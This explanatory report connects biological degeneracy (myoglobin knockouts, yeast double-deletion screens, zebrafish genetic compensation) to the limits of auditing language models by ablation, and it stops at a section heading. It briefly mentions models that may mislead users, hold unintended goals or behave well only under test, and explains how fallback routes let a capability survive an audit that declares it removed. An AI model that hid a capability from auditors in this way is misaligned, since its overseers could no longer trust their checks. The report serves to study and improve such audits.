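# Degeneracy in biological systems and what it implies for auditing neural networks

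## What is degeneracy, and why does it matter to an auditor?

In biology, degeneracy is the ability of structurally different parts to perform the same function. Biologists often use it to explain why removing a part that looks essential has no visible effect. People who examine trained AI models run into the same puzzle, because one of their main methods is also to remove a part and see what changes.

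Myoglobin, the protein that gives red muscle its colour, is a good example. It binds oxygen, and physiologists supposed that it helped carry oxygen from the blood to the mitochondria, the structures in which a cell burns its fuel. Garry, Ordway and colleagues bred mice that lacked the gene for it (*Mice without myoglobin*, 1998). The mice had pale hearts, but they were fertile, exercised normally and breathed normally when oxygen was low. The group concluded that pregnancy and exercise do not require myoglobin.

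A year later, in *Disruption of myoglobin in mice induces multiple compensatory mechanisms*, Gödecke, Flögel and colleagues (1999) disabled the same gene and saw the same healthy-looking mice, but came close to the opposite conclusion. Hearts without myoglobin had 4,140 capillaries per square millimetre, against 3,111 in ordinary hearts, and about a third more blood flowed through them. The extra capillaries shortened the distance oxygen had to travel, so the missing protein mattered less. Gödecke and colleagues took these changes as a sign that myoglobin is normally important.

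Both groups studied much the same mouse, but they disagree about whether its apparent health shows that the missing part was not needed. That inference is only as good as the search for whatever else changed in the animal. The search can be hard because the changes can be too small to notice without measuring for them. The myoglobin review *A versatile delivery vehicle for cellular oxygen and fuels or metabolic sensor?* cites an estimate that a 4% rise in the share of red cells in the blood would make up for the loss, as would a 16% rise in capillary density.

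Not every knockout (the permanent disabling of a gene) that has no visible effect triggers a compensating change. Hejlesen, Kjær-Sørensen and colleagues (2023), in *Generation and validation of a myoglobin knockout zebrafish model*, found that fish without myoglobin developed normally, and that the only gene in their hearts whose activity changed more than fourfold was the myoglobin gene itself. Fish in a laboratory tank may have little use for myoglobin, or something already present may do its job, and the fish's health is consistent with either explanation.

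### Degeneracy and redundancy

Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally presented the general version of the idea in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), distinguishing degeneracy from redundancy in the engineering sense, where identical parts perform the same function. *Network, degeneracy and bow tie* (Tieri, Grignolio and colleagues, 2010) illustrates the difference with boats. A boat with two identical engines has redundancy, while one with sails and oars has degeneracy because either can move it, by different means. Bad fuel stops both engines, but the oars still work when there is no wind for the sails. Sails and oars also have separate uses, since an oar can push the boat off a dock and a sail can drive it while the crew rests.

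Whitacre and Bender (2010), in *Networked buffering*, build that last point into the definition. Two parts A and B are purely redundant if F(A, e) = F(B, e) in every condition e, where F(A, e) is the function that A performs in e. They are degenerate if they differ in structure and the equality holds in some conditions but not in others. This sense of the word is stricter, and more useful here. It means that two degenerate parts can look exactly like two redundant ones to an auditor who compares them under only one condition.

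The genetic code is the textbook case of degeneracy. A gene is a string of chemical letters that the cell reads three at a time. There are 64 possible triplets, or codons, but only 20 standard amino acids, so most amino acids have several codons. UCU and AGU both specify serine, so a cell that reads either one adds the same amino acid to its protein. The difference between them only shows when a mutation occurs. Changing the first letter of UCU to C makes the codon specify proline, while changing the first letter of AGU to G makes it specify glycine.

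*Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* lists "distributed redundancy", "functional redundancy" and "distributed robustness" among the names for degeneracy. Researchers who study AI models mostly use "redundancy" for both degeneracy and redundancy in the strict sense.

### From the genetic code to a general thesis

The term came from physics, where quantum theorists used it for different states with the same energy. According to Tieri and colleagues, Francis Crick brought it into biology in 1955, in a paper on how several codons could stand for one amino acid. In immunology, where the prevailing view had been that each antibody fits one target, David Talmage proposed in 1959 that many different antibodies react with the same target. A decade later, Herman Eisen named this degeneracy.

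Edelman, who shared a Nobel Prize for working out the structure of antibodies, made the overlap central to his account of immunity. The microbes a body will meet can't be predicted, but it can still respond to them because it has a large and varied stock of antibodies, several of which fit any given microbe more or less well. Edelman later applied the idea to the brain, with groups of neurons in place of antibodies.

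The 2001 paper went much further. Edelman and Gally listed 22 examples and argued that degeneracy occurs at every level of biological organisation. Four of them give an idea of the range:

- Protein chains with different sequences can fold into structures that do the same job.
- A cell can often make or break down a substance by several parallel chemical pathways.
- Nervous systems with different local wiring can produce the same behaviour.
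- People can convey one message in a great many ways.

They also claimed that degeneracy is both a prerequisite for natural selection and an inevitable result of it. Without degeneracy, every part would have a job that nothing else could do, so almost any mutation would break something and few variants would survive for selection to act on. Selection, in turn, depends on whether an organism survives and reproduces, regardless of which parts made that possible. Nothing in the process restricts each function to one part. But a long list of examples cannot establish that degeneracy is inevitable. Whitacre and Bender, who are sympathetic to the thesis, think organisms probably acquire much of their degeneracy passively, and they decline to infer that it is there because it was useful.

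The thesis is based on a contrast between designed and selected systems. In a designed system, each part has an assigned job. An engineer can look up what an alternator is for and predict what will stop if it is removed. When designers want a safety margin, they usually add a second copy. Because selection doesn't assign jobs to parts, a biologist has to infer what a gene is "for" from what happens in the organism, and the answer may change with the conditions. People make trained neural networks without designing them part by part, so it is debatable which kind of system they are.

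### The parts of a language model

A language model is a program that takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a score for every token that might come next. The scores depend on the model's weights, which are numbers, often billions of them. During training, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a huge body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the predictions slightly better. No engineer decides what a particular weight is for. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the model uses the same ones for every prompt.

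Most language models are transformers, and much of the vocabulary for analyzing their internals comes from *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021). A transformer is a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, that runs from the bottom of the stack to the top. Each layer has attention heads, which carry information from one token's stream to another's, for instance from a name early in a sentence to the place where the model must produce that name again. Each layer also has an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which works on one token at a time and contains thousands of neurons. Each neuron computes a single number, its activation, which sets how strongly it adds its own fixed pattern to the stream.

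Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe how these components communicate: each reads from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. The stream at the top of the stack is therefore a sum,

x_final = x_0 + o_1 + o_2 + … + o_n,

where x_0 is the token's starting representation and each o is what one component added. The model computes its scores from x_final. This arrangement leaves plenty of room for overlap, since any number of components can push the sum towards the same answer. It also means that taking out one component changes the input of every later one that reads what it wrote.

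Ablation means removing or overwriting a component's output while the model runs. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (2025) presents it as a way to test whether the component is necessary for a behaviour. The weights don't change, so the damage lasts only as long as the run. The choice of replacement can affect the result. Zero ablation replaces the output with zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output, and resampling uses its output on another prompt.

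*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) reports a small experiment that shows how much the choice of replacement value matters. A small model answered two-option questions about capital cities. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero shrank the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But giving the selected neurons the values they had taken on other capital questions hardly changed the lead, because their activations were nearly the same whatever the question. The model's answer depended on that constant signal, which zeroing removed. The experiment gave no sign that the neurons carried information about any particular capital, such as Paris.

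Researchers usually go beyond single components and study circuits. A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is said to carry out a particular behaviour. It is faithful if it reproduces the full model's behaviour on the task when everything else is removed or overwritten. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five models. The circuits differed in structure but, as far as the tests could show, computed the same thing. The group compares this to degeneracy in Edelman and Gally's sense.

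An audit examines a trained model to establish whether it has a given capability, tendency or objective, such as the ability to help someone make a pathogen, a tendency to mislead users when it benefits from doing so, or a goal its developers never intended. Auditors can test for these by prompting the model, but it may behave well in a test for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. This makes it appealing to examine the model's internals. If an auditor could find the part responsible for a behaviour and remove it, the result would seem to settle the question.

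### Standing backup and triggered compensation

Whether it does settle the matter depends on what else in the model could sustain the behaviour. A fallback is any part or route that sustains the behaviour when the usual one is gone. Fallbacks come about in two ways. A standing backup, like the oars on a sailing boat, is already active, or already wired to respond in proportion, before anyone removes anything. Triggered compensation is a change that the loss itself causes, like the extra capillaries in Gödecke and colleagues' mice.

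Ablation leaves a model's weights unchanged, so the model cannot grow anything new in response. It could still contain a backup component that switches on only when another fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) tested for this in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* by gradually reducing the signal from the one or two neurons that most influenced a model's true-or-false verdicts, instead of deleting it. A component that switches on at the loss should stay constant until some threshold and then change abruptly, while one already wired to respond should change steadily from the start. Across four models, the responses were close to linear, and 68 of the 81 downstream units tested had a slope reliably different from zero. On this task, at least, the apparent self-repair was mostly an existing response that the ablation made visible.

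This is fairly good news for an auditor, because a standing backup can, in principle, be found by examining the intact model. The same examination can completely miss triggered compensation, which appears only after damage.

### Two inferences that may fail

The first inference is that if removing a part changes nothing, the part is unused. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) uses an example from the philosophy of causation to explain why this inference can fail. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and the bottle shatters. Either rock alone would have shattered it, so if we test the throws by removing one at a time, neither seems to have broken the bottle.

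The same thing can happen in a network when an effect levels off. Suppose a neuron B responds to two others according to B = min(1, A₁ + A₂), and both A₁ and A₂ equal 1. Then B equals 1, and it stays at 1 if we ablate either A₁ or A₂ alone. If we ablate both, B falls to 0. Only this double knockout, as a geneticist would call it, shows that either neuron contributes to B.

How often this happens in real models is less clear. Mueller argues that redundancy (overlapping effects of all kinds, including degeneracy) is very common in neural networks, but he concedes that these effects usually add together in large language models. If B were A₁ + A₂, removing either neuron would halve it, and a careful auditor would notice. When he wrote, nobody had demonstrated a full two-rocks case in a large language model. Researchers had instead found backup components whose contribution appears only once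 the main component is removed, as if Suzy's rock always arrived first.

The obvious remedy is to test parts in combination, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part. Yavuz could measure all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, whereas 40 neurons have more than a trillion subsets.

The second inference is that a behaviour is gone because removing a part stopped it. This conclusion is more tempting because the ablation has a visible effect. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both feeding a third that predicts the names of countries. The two detectors respond to different things, but they may be hard to tell apart on a narrow set of prompts. Suppose an auditor ablates the geography detector, tests the model only on questions about rivers and borders, and finds that it no longer names countries. The auditor reports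 that the ability is gone, but the model can still name a country when a user asks about a prime minister, because the political detector still works.

The two detectors are degenerate in the strict sense, and the mistake was to treat one set of conditions as all of them. Testing more prompts would have revealed the mistake here. That would help less if the second route became active only on an unusual input or after a little further training, because the auditor would have to think of that input or do that training before anyone else did.

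## How can degeneracy be measured?

*Measures of degeneracy and redundancy in biological networks* (1999), by Giulio Tononi, Olaf Sporns and Gerald Edelman, proposes a way to measure how much a system's parts overlap. Their method is to disturb some of the system's units at random, calculate how much of the disturbance reaches the output, and repeat this for groups of every size. If small groups already have most of the whole system's influence on the output, the units must overlap.

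They measure influence as mutual information, which is built from entropy. Entropy, written H, is uncertainty counted in bits. One toss of a fair coin has one bit of entropy, and two separate tosses have two. The mutual information between a group of units X and an output O is

MI(X; O) = H(X) + H(O) − H(X, O),

where H(X, O) is the entropy of the two taken together. Suppose a unit is on or off with equal probability and the output copies it. Each has one bit of entropy, but the pair also has only one, since knowing either settles the other. The mutual information is therefore 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. If the output ignored the unit and went on or off at random for other reasons, the pair would have two bits and the mutual information would be zero.

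Mutual information is symmetric, so it can't show which of two variables affects the other. Paclet and Duprat (2026), in *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy*, explain why this is a problem in the spinal cord, where neurons command muscles, muscles send signals back to the same circuit, and commands from the brain affect both. Tononi and colleagues avoid this problem by injecting noise only into the chosen units, so any variation the output then shares with those units must come from them.

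### Scoring redundancy and degeneracy

For a system X of n units, the redundancy score is

R(X; O) = MI(X₁; O) + … + MI(Xₙ; O) − MI(X; O).

If two units carry the same information about the output, the sum counts it twice, but the figure for the whole system counts it once. The score measures this overlap whether or not the units are identical, so it covers more than redundancy in the engineering sense.

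The degeneracy score is

D(X; O) = Σₖ [ ⟨MI(Xᵏ; O)⟩ − (k/n) MI(X; O) ], for k from 1 to n,

where the angle brackets stand for the average over all groups of k units. If the units made equal and separate contributions, a group of k would carry k/n of the whole system's information. The score adds up how far the real averages exceed that share. Albert, DasGupta and colleagues (2011), in *A New Computationally Efficient Measure of Topological Redundancy*, give another version of the formula from the 1999 paper. It splits the system into a group and everything else, adds the information that each side carries, and subtracts what the whole carries. The result is positive when both sides can produce the same change in the output, which is also when removing one side is most likely to mislead.

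Three small systems show how the scores behave. Each has three units, and each unit can flip certain bits of the output. If two units flip the same bit, it returns to its original value. The noise gives each flip a 50% chance of happening.

- Separate units: the output has three bits, and each unit controls one of its own.
- Copies: the output has a single bit, and every unit controls it.
- Overlapping units: the output has three bits. Unit A carries bits 1 and 2, B carries 2 and 3, and C carries 3 and 1.

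In the overlapping system, disturbing one unit varies two bits of the output, and disturbing any two units or all three varies all three bits. The averages for groups of one, two and three units are therefore 2, 3 and 3 bits. Redundancy is 2 + 2 + 2 − 3 = 3, and degeneracy is (2 − 1) + (3 − 2) + (3 − 3) = 2. For the copies, degeneracy is (1 − ⅓) + (1 − ⅔) + (1 − 1) = 1.

| System | One unit | Two units | Three units | Redundancy | Degeneracy |
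|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate units | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Copies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Overlapping units | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Both scores are zero for the separate units and positive for the other two systems, so here they detect overlap. They are much worse at telling copies from degenerate parts. Paclet and Duprat write that the terms of the degeneracy formula cancel for a fully redundant system, but the copies in the table score 1, which is lower than the overlapping units' score only because the copies' output is smaller. If three identical units each controlled all three bits, the averages would be 3, 3 and 3, and degeneracy would be 3, higher than for the overlapping units. The list of averages is more useful than the total. An auditor who sees 2, 3 and 3 knows that any two units can control the whole output but that one unit, on average, cannot.

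The formulas also leave out structure, so someone has to decide what counts as a part. Paclet and Duprat discuss a neuron with four inputs. When any one input is strong enough to make the neuron fire, a review they cite calls the inputs redundant. When the inputs are weaker and unequal, so that only certain combinations make it fire, the review calls those combinations degenerate. The two cases differ only in the strength of the connections, so the distinction depends on treating a connection as part of the input's structure.

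The choice of output matters just as much. In a simulated elbow described in the same paper, smooth movements are still possible without feedback from the tendons, so the feedback seems dispensable. But removing it abolishes the three-phase pattern of muscle activity that accompanies fast movements, so anyone who takes that pattern as the output will conclude that the feedback is essential.

Parts that work only in combination distort both scores. Suppose two units are normally off, and an output turns on only when both are on. Disturbing either unit alone has no effect, while disturbing both gives 0.81 bits. Redundancy is then −0.81 and degeneracy is −0.41. In a larger system, negative amounts can cancel positive ones, so a redundancy score of zero does not rule out overlap.

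### Why the scores are hard to compute

The degeneracy score averages over every group of units, and the number of groups grows rapidly with the number of units, as it does when ablating parts together. Albert and colleagues point out that a system of 100 units has about 10³⁰ groups. Language models have far more units than that.

Sampling the groups would not be enough, because the entropies are also hard to estimate. *Degeneracy measures in biologically plausible random Boolean networks* reports simulations with ten on/off genes and then with 100. With 100 genes, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, and a good estimate requires a run long enough to visit every state at least once. The runs lasted about a thousand steps. Once the researchers disturbed more than about 20 genes, the estimated entropy stopped rising.

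In the ten-gene networks, cutting connections raised the degeneracy score, although it should have destroyed any alternative routes. This was probably because isolated genes had frozen at one value, and a frozen gene scores the same as one held steady by a robust network. When the researchers made every gene flip occasionally at random, cutting connections lowered the score. An auditor who applied the measure to a damaged neural network could also mistake frozen components for robust ones, since zero ablation fixes a component at one value.

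Albert and colleagues avoid these difficulties by looking only at the wiring diagram. They calculate the share of connections that could be deleted without changing which units each unit can raise or lower, directly or through other units. The method is fast enough for networks of several thousand units and, unlike the 1999 redundancy score, identifies which connections are spare. It would be of little use on a neural network, though, because if every unit in one layer feeds every unit in the next, the layer scores zero even when half of its units are copies of the other half.

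### Contribution and dependence

Removing a part that does nothing can look the same as removing a part that has a perfect substitute. In *Geometric robustness theory and biological networks*, Ay and Krakauer (2007) distinguish the two cases with two quantities. Causal contribution is how much the output depends on the part while the system is intact. Exclusion dependence is how much the system's behaviour changes when the part is removed. They define robustness as causal contribution minus exclusion dependence.

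Suppose an output has to copy a random on/off signal. If a single unit carries the signal, it contributes one bit and removing it loses one bit, so robustness is zero. An idle unit contributes nothing and removing it loses nothing, so robustness is again zero. If two units carry the same signal and the output follows one or the other at random, removing either unit loses nothing, because the other has the whole signal. To measure a unit's contribution, we let it vary independently while the other keeps the true signal. The output then matches the true signal only three-quarters of the time, which gives a contribution of log₂(4/3), or about 0.42 bits. Robustness is also 0.42 bits, since removal loses nothing. With three copies, each contributes 0.26 bits.

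Resampling ablation is roughly a test of contribution in this sense. It replaces one component's output with the output that component produced on another prompt, which conflicts with the outputs of the other components. It then checks whether the model's answer changes.

Exclusion dependence is harder to match to an ablation, because Ay and Krakauer assume that the system readjusts optimally after the loss. If an output adds up the signals of two identical units, removing one halves the total, but doubling the weight on the other restores it, so by their definition nothing has been lost. A model with fixed weights cannot make that adjustment, so an ablation may do a lot of damage even when the remaining components have all the information the task requires.

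### Many settings for one function

In mathematics, "degeneracy" can also mean that many settings of a network's parameters (its weights and the constants it adds) give the same function. For example, some neurons pass on their input when it is positive and output zero otherwise. If we double such a neuron's incoming weights and added constant, and halve its outgoing weights, the network computes exactly the same function. Both settings describe the same network, so this kind of degeneracy doesn't involve one part backing up another.

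This sense and the biological one do meet when two neurons always have the same activation. Only the sum of their outgoing weights then matters, so we can shift weight from one to the other without changing any output. In 2024 Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues proposed using such freedom to study the internals of networks, in *Using degeneracy in the loss landscape for mechanistic interpretability*. The "loss landscape" pictures a network's error as height above the space of its parameters, where degeneracy appears as flat ground. They compared an altered network's outputs with those of the original, using what they call the behavioral loss:

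L(θ) = (1/2N) Σₓ ‖f_θ(x) − f_θ*(x)‖².

Here θ* is the trained setting of the parameters, θ is an altered one, and the sum runs over N test inputs.

In *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks*, Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) use this loss to count how many directions in parameter space a network needs. Moving along a direction changes many parameters at once in fixed proportions. They rank the directions around θ* by how sharply the loss rises along each. They then set every parameter to zero and restore the part of the trained solution that lies along the top direction, then along the top two, and so on. The behavioral recovery rank is the number of directions they must restore to bring performance within a chosen tolerance of the trained network's.

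The researchers tested the idea on a task of known difficulty. A "teacher" network with ten hidden neurons and random weights produced the data, and "student" networks with three to 20 hidden neurons learned to imitate it. Each extra neuron gave a student 21 more parameters. Up to ten neurons, the rank grew by 10.8 directions per added neuron, and beyond ten it grew by only 1.7. When the researchers estimated the turning point from the data, they got 9.5 neurons. A student wider than its teacher therefore has many parameters that it hardly needs.

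Matveev and colleagues could not find the spare capacity by pruning. They tried two ways of deleting individual weights and one of deleting whole neurons, leaving the rest of the network unchanged. All three methods kept more parameters as the student networks grew past ten neurons. The researchers infer that the spare capacity is spread across combinations of parameters rather than located in particular neurons or weights.

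A further experiment complicates this explanation. When they refitted the output layer after each deletion, the number of parameters kept by neuron pruning stopped growing with width, though weight pruning still kept more parameters in wider students. Part of the gap had arisen because the surviving neurons could not compensate for the deleted ones. Plain ablation similarly leaves the remaining parts unadjusted, whereas Ay and Krakauer allow for the best possible readjustment.

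Searching a network neuron by neuron can mislead. In a network with spare capacity, a neuron may look necessary because deleting it does damage, even though the others could replace it after a modest refit. Pruning to a small working set also does not show that no other set would work. Searches for the circuit behind a behaviour have the same problem, because other circuits might produce that behaviour too.

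The experiment is very small, however, with only about 430 parameters in the largest student. At tighter tolerances, the rank kept growing with width. It also kept growing in networks trained to recognise handwritten digits, roughly in proportion to their size, although the wider ones were barely more accurate. Each width was trained only once. These networks had at most 152,970 parameters, but the experiments on them still took about 150 hours of GPU time.

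The rank also depends on the inputs used to compare outputs, so a direction that makes no difference on those inputs may still change the network's outputs on others.

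## What does deleting a gene reveal about what the gene does?

Biologists delete a gene to infer what it does from what goes wrong without it, much as auditors ablate components of a neural network. Often nothing visibly goes wrong. Edelman and Gally reported that up to 30% of knockouts are silent in this way, and counted them as evidence of degeneracy. They also cited *Functional characterization of the S. cerevisiae genome by gene deletion and parallel analysis* (1999), an early screen of baker's yeast in which Winzeler, Shoemaker and colleagues measured the growth of more than 500 deletion strains. About 40% of the strains grew more slowly than normal in either a rich or a minimal medium, while the rest showed no such slowdown.

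A consortium of laboratories deleted nearly every gene in this yeast, one per strain. According to *Phenomics approaches to understand genetic networks and gene function in yeast*, only about 1,000 genes were essential, and the cells could survive the loss of any one of about 5,000 others. More than 80% of the genes therefore look dispensable, but survival is an easier test than normal growth. A deletion that slows growth by 10% counts as harmless if researchers measure only survival, so a percentage of silent knockouts means little unless we know what they measured.

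### One growth medium is not enough

The percentage also depends on the conditions in which the yeast is growing. About 80% of deletions have no obvious effect in rich medium, which supplies most of what a cell needs. Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues ran 1,144 assays on the deletion strains, exposing them to various chemicals and environmental stresses, and found that 97% of the deletions measurably affected growth in at least one assay (*The chemical genomic portrait of yeast*, 2008).

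With more than a thousand assays, some strains will look abnormal by chance, so the exact figure depends on how strict the threshold is. But researchers got a similar result in fission yeast, a distant relative, with far fewer conditions. *Broad functional profiling of fission yeast proteins using phenomics and machine learning* describes growing 3,509 strains, each lacking one non-essential gene, in 131 conditions, including different nutrients, drugs and heavy metals. The researchers recorded 103,520 effects across 3,492 mutants, about 30 per mutant.

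Many silent knockouts may therefore resemble the zebrafish without myoglobin, which perhaps had little need for it in a laboratory tank. Edelman and Gally are too quick to infer degeneracy from silent knockouts, since some of those genes may have had no fallback.

### Deleting two genes at once

A double knockout can help show whether a gene has a fallback when deleting it alone has little visible effect. Elkins, Zinn and colleagues (1990), in *Genetic analysis of a Drosophila neural cell adhesion molecule*, studied two proteins in fruit fly embryos. Fasciclin I sits on the surface of certain nerve fibres and helps them stick together. The Abelson kinase is an enzyme inside the cell. Embryos that lacked only one of these proteins had no gross defects in the central nervous system. In embryos that lacked both, the nerve pathways were badly disrupted, especially where fibres cross from one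 side of the body to the other. Some growing fibres did not take their normal route across.

Either protein is enough to guide the fibres along at least roughly the right paths, although one is a surface adhesive and the other is an enzyme. This is degeneracy, and a search for near-copies of fasciclin I would not have found it.

Geneticists call two genes synthetic lethal if cells survive the loss of either one but die without both. Most combined effects are milder than that, so researchers compare the double mutant with what they would expect if the two deletions acted independently. The usual expectation is the product of the two single effects, and the interaction score is the difference:

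ε = f_AB − f_A × f_B

Here f is a strain's growth as a fraction of normal growth. Suppose deleting A or B alone reduces growth to 0.8. The double mutant should then grow at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. If it grows at only 0.3, ε is −0.34, a negative interaction, meaning that losing both genes is worse than expected from the separate losses. If it grows at 0.8, ε is +0.16, a positive interaction, and the second deletion does no further harm. That often happens when two genes contribute to the same non-essential piece of machinery, which the first deletion has already broken.

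*The impact of the genetic background on gene deletion phenotypes* applies the same product rule to one deletion combined with one stressful condition. On this view, a harsh environment exposes a silent gene in much the same way as a second deletion does.

In *A global genetic interaction network maps a wiring diagram of cellular function*, Costanzo, VanderSluis and colleagues (2016) made this comparison for most pairs of yeast genes. They built about 23 million double mutants and found about 550,000 negative interactions and 350,000 positive ones. Cells can't survive without an essential gene, so the researchers weakened those genes instead of deleting them, using mutations that partly disable the protein at a chosen temperature. The average gene had about 100 negative interactions, or 2% of the genes tested with it. Essential genes had about five times as many interactions as nonessential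 genes.

One example from such a map is the gene ARO1, which helps a yeast cell make aromatic amino acids, a group of protein building blocks. The cell can also import these amino acids through transporters, including two encoded by the genes BAP2 and TAT1. ARO1 had strong negative interactions with both transporter genes, as one would expect if making and importing the amino acids are alternative routes to the same supply. The routes are degenerate in the strict sense, because importing only works when the surroundings contain the amino acids.

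ARO1 also had strong negative interactions with a group of six poorly understood genes. These interactions led Costanzo and colleagues to suspect that the genes affected the import route, a function nobody had assigned to them. When they deleted genes from the group, the Bap2 transporter ended up in the wrong part of the cell and the cells took up less phenylalanine, one of the aromatic amino acids.

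Deleting two genes at once may still not reveal what they do. Costanzo and colleagues found relatively few interactions for the ABC transporters, a large family of membrane pumps. They call such families "functionally redundant", meaning that the members' functions overlap, which this report calls degeneracy. If several pumps can do a job, deleting two leaves others to do it. About 1,000 genes, a fifth of the total, had few interactions of any kind, and the group suggests that some of these genes' interactions will appear only in other environments.

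Something similar happens in mice, which have three cyclin D genes that promote cell division. *Genetic compensation* (El-Brolosy and Stainier, 2017) reports that mice lacking one of the three have minimal defects. If researchers delete two, the third becomes more active, and the mice have minor defects only in tissues where this increase does not occur. Testing every set of three genes would resolve such cases, but yeast's roughly 6,000 genes form about 36 billion such sets.

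### Duplicate genes or distributed networks?

Biologists have argued about what compensates for the lost gene in most silent knockouts. It might be a duplicate of that gene, since many genes arose when a stretch of DNA was copied by accident. Or it might be unrelated genes, as with fasciclin I and the Abelson kinase, which compensate for each other.

In *Robustness against mutations in genetic networks of yeast* (2000), Andreas Wagner concluded that interactions among unrelated genes were the major cause of robustness. He reasoned that if duplicate genes were mostly responsible, deleting a gene should do less harm when its duplicate closely resembles it. He did not find that relationship in the yeast data then available.

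Gu, Steinmetz and colleagues repeated the test with growth data for nearly all the single deletions and found the relationship after all (*Role of duplicate genes in genetic robustness against null mutations*, 2003). Genes with a duplicate were more likely to be dispensable than genes without one, and deletions were more often harmless when the duplicates were more similar. Deleting the more active member of a pair was more likely to do severe harm than deleting the less active one. The researchers estimated that duplicates compensate for at least a quarter of the deletions that have no effect.

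Gu and colleagues have the better evidence on the role of duplicates, but their estimate of a quarter is a minimum, so it is compatible with Wagner's view that unrelated genes provide most of the compensation. Neither study could fully separate genes that have a backup from genes that the yeast did not need in the laboratory, and a later result from Hillenmeyer and colleagues suggests that the second group is large. Some of the robustness that both studies tried to explain may therefore not be compensation.

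The interaction map doesn't settle the proportions either. Genes average 100 negative interactions each, far more than duplicates could account for, which favours Wagner's view. But two genes can interact negatively without one backing up the other. Among pairs of essential genes that contribute to the same protein complex, 63% interact negatively, probably because a complex with two damaged parts works worse than a complex with one. For an auditor, looking for components that resemble the ablated one is worth doing but will miss many fallbacks.

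### When a knockdown does more harm than a knockout

Most of the fallbacks described so far could have been in place before the deletion. The third cyclin D gene is an exception, because it became more active after the other two were lost. Research on zebrafish has shown in more detail how such triggered compensation can work. It began with a puzzling difference between two ways of removing a gene's product.

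To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into messenger RNA (mRNA), then reads the codons from the copy. A knockdown reduces the amount of the gene's product, usually temporarily, without altering the gene. In zebrafish, the usual tool is a morpholino, a synthetic molecule that sticks to a particular mRNA and stops the cell from reading it. Since some of the protein generally remains, we might expect a knockdown to have milder effects than a knockout.

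Rossi, Kontarakis and colleagues (2015), in *Genetic compensation induced by deleterious mutations but not gene knockdowns*, found that disabling egfl7, a gene active in the lining of blood vessels, harmed fish less than reducing the amount of its protein. They deleted four of the gene's letters, which shifted the reading of every later codon and soon produced a "stop" signal. The mutated gene encoded a useless fragment of 77 amino acids instead of the full 277. Fewer than 5% of the mutant fish had bleeding in the brain, and the mutants could grow into fertile adults. But when they injected normal embryos with a morpholino that cut the amount of the protein by about 80%, the embryos developed severe blood vessel defects.

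The researchers then compared more than 6,000 proteins in mutant and normal embryos. Only Emilin3a, which shares an important section with the Egfl7 protein, differed significantly, and it was more than five times as abundant in the mutants. Two related emilin genes were also more active in the mutants, but none of the three genes responded to the knockdown. Injecting emilin mRNA along with the morpholino restored normal circulation in a significant proportion of embryos, so the extra emilins were at least part of the reason the mutants were healthy.

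### Could the knockdown be at fault?

A simpler possible explanation for results like this is that the gene was never needed and the morpholino harmed the embryos in some other way, by sticking to the wrong mRNA or by being toxic. Biologists call this an off-target effect. A common warning sign is increased activity of p53, a gene involved in the cell's response to damage.

The main evidence for this view comes from Kok, Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Reverse Genetic Screening Reveals Poor Correlation between Morpholino-Induced and Mutant Phenotypes*. They made zebrafish with mutations in more than 20 genes and found that only a small proportion of the genes were necessary for normal embryos. In *Genotype to Phenotype*, a review of the dispute, Salanga and Salanga (2021) report that ten of the mutants lacked the defects the group had expected from earlier work, and that only three had defects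 similar to those from knockdowns. Kok and colleagues concluded that off-target effects were more common than people had thought. Other groups reached similar conclusions about single genes. For example, knocking down pak4 had caused lethal defects in blood vessels, but fish with a disabled pak4 gene looked normal.

Both explanations predict healthy mutants, so finding them doesn't show which explanation is right. A better test is to inject the morpholino into mutants that already lack the protein. If the harm comes from losing the protein, these mutants should be unaffected, whereas an off-target effect should harm them too.

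Rossi and colleagues injected the morpholino into the offspring of parents that each had one normal and one mutant copy of egfl7. On average, a quarter of such offspring have two mutant copies, so the group would have expected eight among the 32 injected embryos with blood vessel defects, but they found only three. At half the dose, only one of the 42 embryos with defects had two mutant copies, compared with eight of the ten that looked normal. One nanogram of the morpholino left p53 activity unchanged, but two or four nanograms raised it. A reagent that is specific at one dose can therefore cause harm unrelated to its target gene at higher doses.

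Healthy mutants in this test don't rule out toxicity, because the extra emilins might protect blood vessels from an unrelated toxic effect as well as from the loss of Egfl7. But the group also reduced egfl7 activity with CRISPR interference, which blocks the copying of the gene into mRNA. This cut egfl7 mRNA by about 60% and also damaged blood vessels, and two unrelated methods are unlikely to have the same off-target effect.

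Diofano, Weinmann and colleagues (2020), in *Genetic compensation prevents myopathy and heart failure in an in vivo model*, ran the same test on bag3, a gene that helps muscle cells dispose of damaged proteins. They touched three-day-old zebrafish embryos and counted how many responded by swimming away:

| Fish | No injection | Injected with bag3 morpholino |
|---|---|---|
| Two normal copies of bag3 | 93% | 9% |
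| Two mutant copies of bag3 | 95% | 96% |

The morpholino almost abolished the response in normal fish and had no effect on the mutants, so its effect was specific to bag3. The mutants had more of a related protein, Bag2. Knocking down Bag2 caused severe heart and muscle defects in the mutants but not in fish with a normal copy of bag3.

The researchers also made the embryos swim in a thick liquid, which puts more strain on their muscles, to see whether the mutation would then have a visible effect. The mutants coped as well as their siblings. But from about nine months of age, the mutants died at a higher rate than normal fish, a difference that the stress test and many other measurements in the first week had not revealed.

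### How a damaged gene can activate its relatives

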